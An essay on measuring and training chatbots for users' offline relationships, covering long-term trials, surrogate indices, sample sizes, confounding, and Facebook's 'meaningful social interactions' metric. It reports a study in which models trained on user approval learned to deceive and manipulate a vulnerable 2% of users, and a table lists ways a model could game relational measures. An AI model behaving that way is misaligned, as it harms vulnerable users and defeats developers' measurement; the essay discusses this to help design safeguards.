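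Large companies already know how to run such tests. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts, most of them from online platforms. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, typically lasting three days to three months.

Another option is to have a language model grade each reply for behaviours that trials have shown to matter. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) suggest rewarding replies that invite the user to see another point of view, or offer emotional support without endorsing the user's version of events. This is the cheapest option because the grader needs only the conversation. Anthropic already trains Claude in a similar way to reduce sycophancy.

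It is hard to know which behaviours to score. Endorsing one side of a quarrel is the best-supported candidate, since it made people less willing to apologize in experiments by Cheng and colleagues. Warmth is a poor candidate, because changing it had no clear effect on social health in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. Even a well-chosen behaviour can stop working once a model is trained to score well on it. For example, a model could end every reply by asking how the other person might feel, and users would soon skip the question. So the developer would have to repeat the trial with the newly trained model.

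Finally, users' later reports could serve as the reward. Anderson and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps asking for reassurance about whether another person is interested in them. Each comforting answer looks fine by itself, but weeks of them can delay an honest look at the situation. Asking users later about regret could reveal this problem, which ratings of each reply would miss. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) and *Long-term Measurements* (2026) also propose training on how users' judgements change over time.

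A later report gives little information about which replies contributed to the outcome. If Marta gets 20 replies a day for four weeks and then answers one question, the developer has one number for 560 replies. Anderson and colleagues describe a partial solution, a value model that predicts the eventual outcome from an unfinished conversation. Each reply's score is the change in the prediction after that reply. If the prediction of Marta's later satisfaction rises from 5.0 to 5.2, the reply scores 0.2. The scores add up to the last prediction minus the first, so the model can't raise its total by making the prediction swing up and down. But the method depends on how accurate the predictions are.

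### Predicting a slow outcome from fast signals

Even a four-week test can't measure an outcome that takes a year to appear. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine several short-term signals into a prediction of the long-term outcome. The method requires an experiment that records the short-term signals and a separate dataset that records both those signals and the long-term outcome for the same people.

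In words, the surrogate index is the average long-term outcome among people with the same short-term signals and the same background. The estimated long-term effect of a new model is the average index among its users minus the average index among users of the old model. In symbols:

- μ(*s*, *x*) = E[*Y* | *S* = *s*, *X* = *x*], estimated from the separate data
- effect = E[μ(*S*, *X*) | new model] − E[μ(*S*, *X*) | old model], estimated from the randomized experiment

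Here *Y* is the long-term outcome, *S* the short-term signals, *X* the person's background before the experiment, and E an average.

When the relationships are linear, the calculation takes only multiplication and addition. Suppose *Y* is weekly hours of company after a year, and the signals after two weeks are weekly hours of company and how often someone asked a person for advice. In the separate data, each extra hour of company at two weeks goes with 0.4 more hours at one year, and each extra request for advice goes with 0.2 more hours. If the new model raises company by 0.5 hours but lowers requests by 0.3, the predicted long-term effect is 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.14 hours a week.

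The key assumption is surrogacy, which means that once we know a person's short-term signals and background, knowing which model they used must not help us predict their long-term outcome any better. This fails if the model also affects the outcome in ways the signals don't capture. For example, a model might leave contact unchanged for two weeks while gradually raising what users expect of their friends. The method also requires that the signals predict the outcome in the same way in both sets of data, and that the experiment's groups are comparable, which random assignment ensures.

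Athey and colleagues illustrate the danger with advertising. If people who click on informative advertisements often buy the product, clicks predict sales. But when a company switches to clickbait, clicks rise without increasing sales. Similarly, early contact could stop predicting later contact if a chatbot pesters users into meeting people, because they might go out twice to please it and then stop. Adding signals such as whether they enjoyed the meeting would reduce the error.

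The method has worked reasonably well elsewhere. In a Californian job-training experiment, Athey and colleagues found that 18 months of data were enough to estimate the effect on employment over nine years. Their standard error was 35% smaller than when they used the long-term data directly. *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) compared such predictions with the results of nine long trials in development economics and found that the predictions tended to be too low.

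Sigerson and colleagues report that companies often do about as well with a short-term version of the outcome, such as contact at two weeks in place of contact at one year. They stress that a company can't check any such stand-in without running at least some long experiments. Most randomized trials of chatbots have lasted six weeks or less, so researchers building a surrogate index for friendship would currently have to estimate its weights from panel studies, which are subject to self-selection.

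### Why usage logs credit the wrong model

A developer that asks users how they are doing and matches the answers to its logs, without running experiments, can end up rewarding a model for recoveries the model did not cause.

One version of a chatbot can appear to reduce loneliness more than another simply because more of its users were going to feel better anyway. Suppose people who start confiding in a chatbot after a breakup have a loneliness score of 24 out of 32, which falls to 21 within two months whatever they do, while other users stay at 16. Version A comes out in January, when 60% of new users have just been through a breakup, and version B in June, when only 20% have. The average fall is 1.8 points with version A (0.6 × 3) and 0.6 points with version B (0.2 × 3). Version A appears three times as good, although neither version helped anyone. If the developer had randomly assigned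 new users to A or B, both versions would have had the same mix of users and the difference would have been about zero.

The same error can get into training. People who have just had a breakup tend to get sympathetic replies, and they tend to recover. A value model trained on the logs may therefore learn that sympathetic replies predict recovery, and a chat model trained on its predictions will become more sympathetic whether or not sympathy helps. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes the extreme case, in which a change that improves the short-term signal makes the long-term outcome worse.

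Statistical adjustment is unreliable. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month advertising experiment on Pandora, a music service, in which researchers compared the experimental results with estimates from observational data. A range of methods, including ones with rich controls, often gave biased estimates, and some got the direction of the effect wrong.

Randomizing model versions solves this problem, provided that the developer also follows up the people who stopped using the chatbot.

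### How many people a comparison takes

A developer can calculate in advance how many people it needs. For two equal groups, the number in each is:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² ≈ 15.7 ÷ *d*²

Here *d* is the true difference, measured in standard deviations (SD). The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 comes from requiring 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

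Detecting a difference of 0.10 SD therefore takes about 1,570 people per version, nine times the 175 or so needed to detect 0.30 SD. Adjusting for people's answers to the first survey would reduce the 1,570 to about 865 if those answers correlate at 0.67 with their final ones, as loneliness scores did when Xu and colleagues retested pupils. But if only one user in five answers the final survey, the developer would have to enrol 7,850 people per version to get 1,570 answers.

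By the same formula, the developer also needs about 1,570 people per version to have an 80% chance of ruling out harm of 0.10 SD or more if the new model is actually no worse. Ruling out harm of that size is a better standard for a release than "no significant difference", which a company could meet just by running a small study.

Each comparison produces one result for one pair of models, while training requires scores for a very large number of replies. Relational outcomes are therefore much better suited to choosing between finished models than to training a model on individual replies.

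### What to measure, and how a model could game it

A model can game a measure without intending to cheat, because training favours whatever raises the score. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models to win approval from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

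Suppose a model made 2% of its users worse off by one standard deviation and did not affect the rest. The average would fall by 0.02 SD, and detecting that would take about 39,000 people per version. A developer would also have to look at the users who did worst and, with their consent, read some of their conversations.

The table lists six candidate measures.

| Outcome | How to collect it | Has an experiment moved it? | How a model could game it |
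|---|---|---|---|
| In-person contact | Short daily diary | Yes. It rose when Zhao and colleagues took AI away | Pester users to go out, or prompt them to report trivial encounters |
| Loneliness | Questionnaire | Yes, but a chat with a companion brings only brief relief | Be especially good company just before the survey |
| Satisfaction with relationships | Rating scale | Probably. It was 0.20 SD lower with sycophantic than with neutral AI | Lower users' expectations, or encourage them to drop difficult friends |
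| Advice-seeking from people | Ask whom the user consulted about their last problem | Partly. Sycophantic AI shifted people's preferences, but nobody has counted real requests | Give worse advice, so that users have to ask someone else |
| Skill scored by raters | Recorded conversations with a person | Yes, with practice programs, but not with ordinary chatbots | Teach phrases that raters reward |
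| Emotional dependence | Questionnaire | Yes. Distress at parting was 6 points out of 100 higher with relationship-seeking AI in the trial by Kirk and colleagues | Turn cold towards users who need support |

In-person contact is the best main target. Experiments have changed how much of it people have, and a chatbot can't supply it by being better company. But more contact isn't always better, so a developer should measure satisfaction too. If a model pesters people into evenings they don't enjoy, contact will go up while satisfaction goes down. If it talks users into leaving some friends, they might be more satisfied with the friendships that remain, but their in-person contact would probably fall.

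Loneliness is a worse training target than it seems, because the quickest way for a chatbot to reduce it is to provide the company itself. How often users ask other people for advice is worth tracking, but rewarding a chatbot for increasing it would also reward poor answers, which send users elsewhere for help. Dependence on the chatbot works better as a limit than as a target, because a useless chatbot would get a perfect score. The developer would reject any model that exceeds the limit.

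Recording and rating conversations is expensive, but a developer needs few of them if the effect is large. Testing a practice program that improves skill by 0.9 SD, as SOPHIE did, would take only about 20 people per group. Ordinary chat probably has a much smaller effect, if any. Detecting an effect of 0.30 SD would take about 350 people in total, which is feasible once a year for an important model.

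The developer should keep at least one of its chosen measures out of both training and the choice between model versions. If the target improves but the reserved measure doesn't, the model has probably learned to game the target.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook has already tried to optimize a product for relationships. In January 2018, Adam Mosseri, then head of its News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the feed would favour posts likely to start conversations, especially between friends and family. Mark Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but get more out of it.

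Facebook also had a commercial motive. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a *Wall Street Journal* article that drew on internal documents, reported that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and that staff feared users might eventually leave.

The company scored "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, with points. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth five, and a significant comment, a message or a reshare with text was worth 30. Multipliers adjusted the points depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

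The points did not depend on whether an interaction was friendly. Before multipliers, a photo of someone's late dog with 60 likes and five kind comments would score 210. A post insulting a neighbouring town, with 20 likes, 40 angry emojis and 30 furious comments, would score 1,120. According to Nieman Lab (2021), Facebook gave reactions five times the value of a like because they showed that a post had made a greater emotional impression, but that impression could be anger.

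The change partly worked by Facebook's own measures. Time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But in a Facebook survey in the summer of 2018, many users said their feeds had got worse. The company's data scientists later wrote that the change had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news, because publishers and parties had learned that outrage drew comments. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative.

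The parties' accounts are weak evidence by themselves, because the parties could use them to excuse their own behaviour. Facebook's tests are stronger evidence. Part of the formula promoted posts that people were likely to share or comment on further down a chain of reshares. Early tests showed that weakening this part for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. When staff proposed extending it to other posts, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but according to an internal memo, the company would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook was now using MSI, a metric it had introduced to bring people together, to decide which fixes to launch.

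Facebook disputed much of the criticism. A spokesperson told FOX Business that the change was meant to encourage conversations between family and friends, and that partisan divisions had been growing since long before social media. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told the *Journal* that people exploit any optimization and that the company had a team to limit the damage. Clegg (2021) denied in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* that Facebook ignored inconvenient research, and said that some proposed fixes would have had drawbacks that outweighed their benefits.

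Facebook's data scientists found that the formula rewarded divisive posts, and Backstrom's reply more or less accepts that. The point about long-standing divisions is fair, but the data scientists did not blame the formula for the world's divisions.

Facebook had anticipated some of this, and Mosseri's announcement said the company would demote posts that goad people into commenting. Facebook also had early warning from the surveys, so better measurement alone would not have prevented the problem. A developer that adopts a relational target should decide beforehand what survey result would make it abandon the target, and preferably publish that decision. It should also measure how people interact away from its product. If it rewarded a chatbot for every conversation that mentions a friend, the chatbot could score well by encouraging users to complain about their friends.

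### Objections

Asking people about their friendships and giving the answers to an AI company is intrusive. Anderson and colleagues reply that the surveys should be voluntary and collect as little as possible, and that companies already optimize their products using engagement data, with less scrutiny. This is a good defence of testing before release, which needs only each person's answers and the version they used. It is a weaker defence of using later reports as a reward, because the developer would have to link those reports to private conversations, which also describe friends and relatives who never agreed to take part. If the surveys are voluntary, the results also may not apply to people who decline.

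A relational target also risks paternalism. Marta may have moved to a new city partly to be left alone, and it isn't obvious that a company should decide she needs more time with other people. Anderson and colleagues therefore propose an optional mode instead of a new default. Users would choose whether the assistant simply does what they ask, thinks a problem through with them, or challenges them, and they could overrule it at any time. The researchers admit that labels and default settings would still influence what people choose.

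The best reply is that every chatbot influences people's choices. A model trained on users' immediate approval already pushes them towards whatever they enjoy hearing, and users tended to choose the sycophantic version when Ibrahim and colleagues let them try several. A developer could respect people's wishes more directly by asking them, before they talk to the model, whether they want to see more of other people, and using contact as a training target only for those who say yes. If the developer asked later, the model could learn to talk them out of the goal.

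Repeatedly telling a housebound widower to ring someone can be cruel if his friends have died. This is a strong objection to a grader that gives points for mentioning other people, since the model would earn them whether or not he had anyone to ring. Rewarding actual contact avoids this because useless reminders earn no points, but the model then gains nothing by helping someone whose contact is unlikely to increase. For these users, the developer would need a different measure, such as their mood during the day, and should check that they don't do worse under the new model. The developer could also reward help with finding company, such as looking up a lunch club that provides transport, if a trial showed that this works.

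The objection that probably matters most to companies is lost revenue, since people may use a chatbot less if it succeeds in sending them back to their friends. The usual reply is that treating users well is good for business in the long run, and Sigerson and colleagues list cases that support it. When Facebook sent people fewer, more relevant notifications, they spent less time on the platform at first but more than the control group after a year. When YouTube demoted videos it had classed as trashy or tabloid-style, viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than the comparison group's after three months.

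These reversals do happen, but the experts at the workshop agreed that short-term and long-term effects usually go in the same direction and that reversals are overrepresented in published examples. In both cases, people also came back to the product, whereas someone who has rebuilt a circle of friends may have no reason to return to a companion chatbot.

A relational target would put less of a general-purpose assistant's business at risk than a companion app's. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of ChatGPT messages in the analysis that Zhao and colleagues cite. If a relational target cut those conversations by a tenth, total use would fall by about 0.2%, or more if those conversations keep some people subscribed. With the same reduction, a company that sells only companionship could lose a tenth of its business, so it is unlikely to adopt such a target unless customers or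 regulators demand it.
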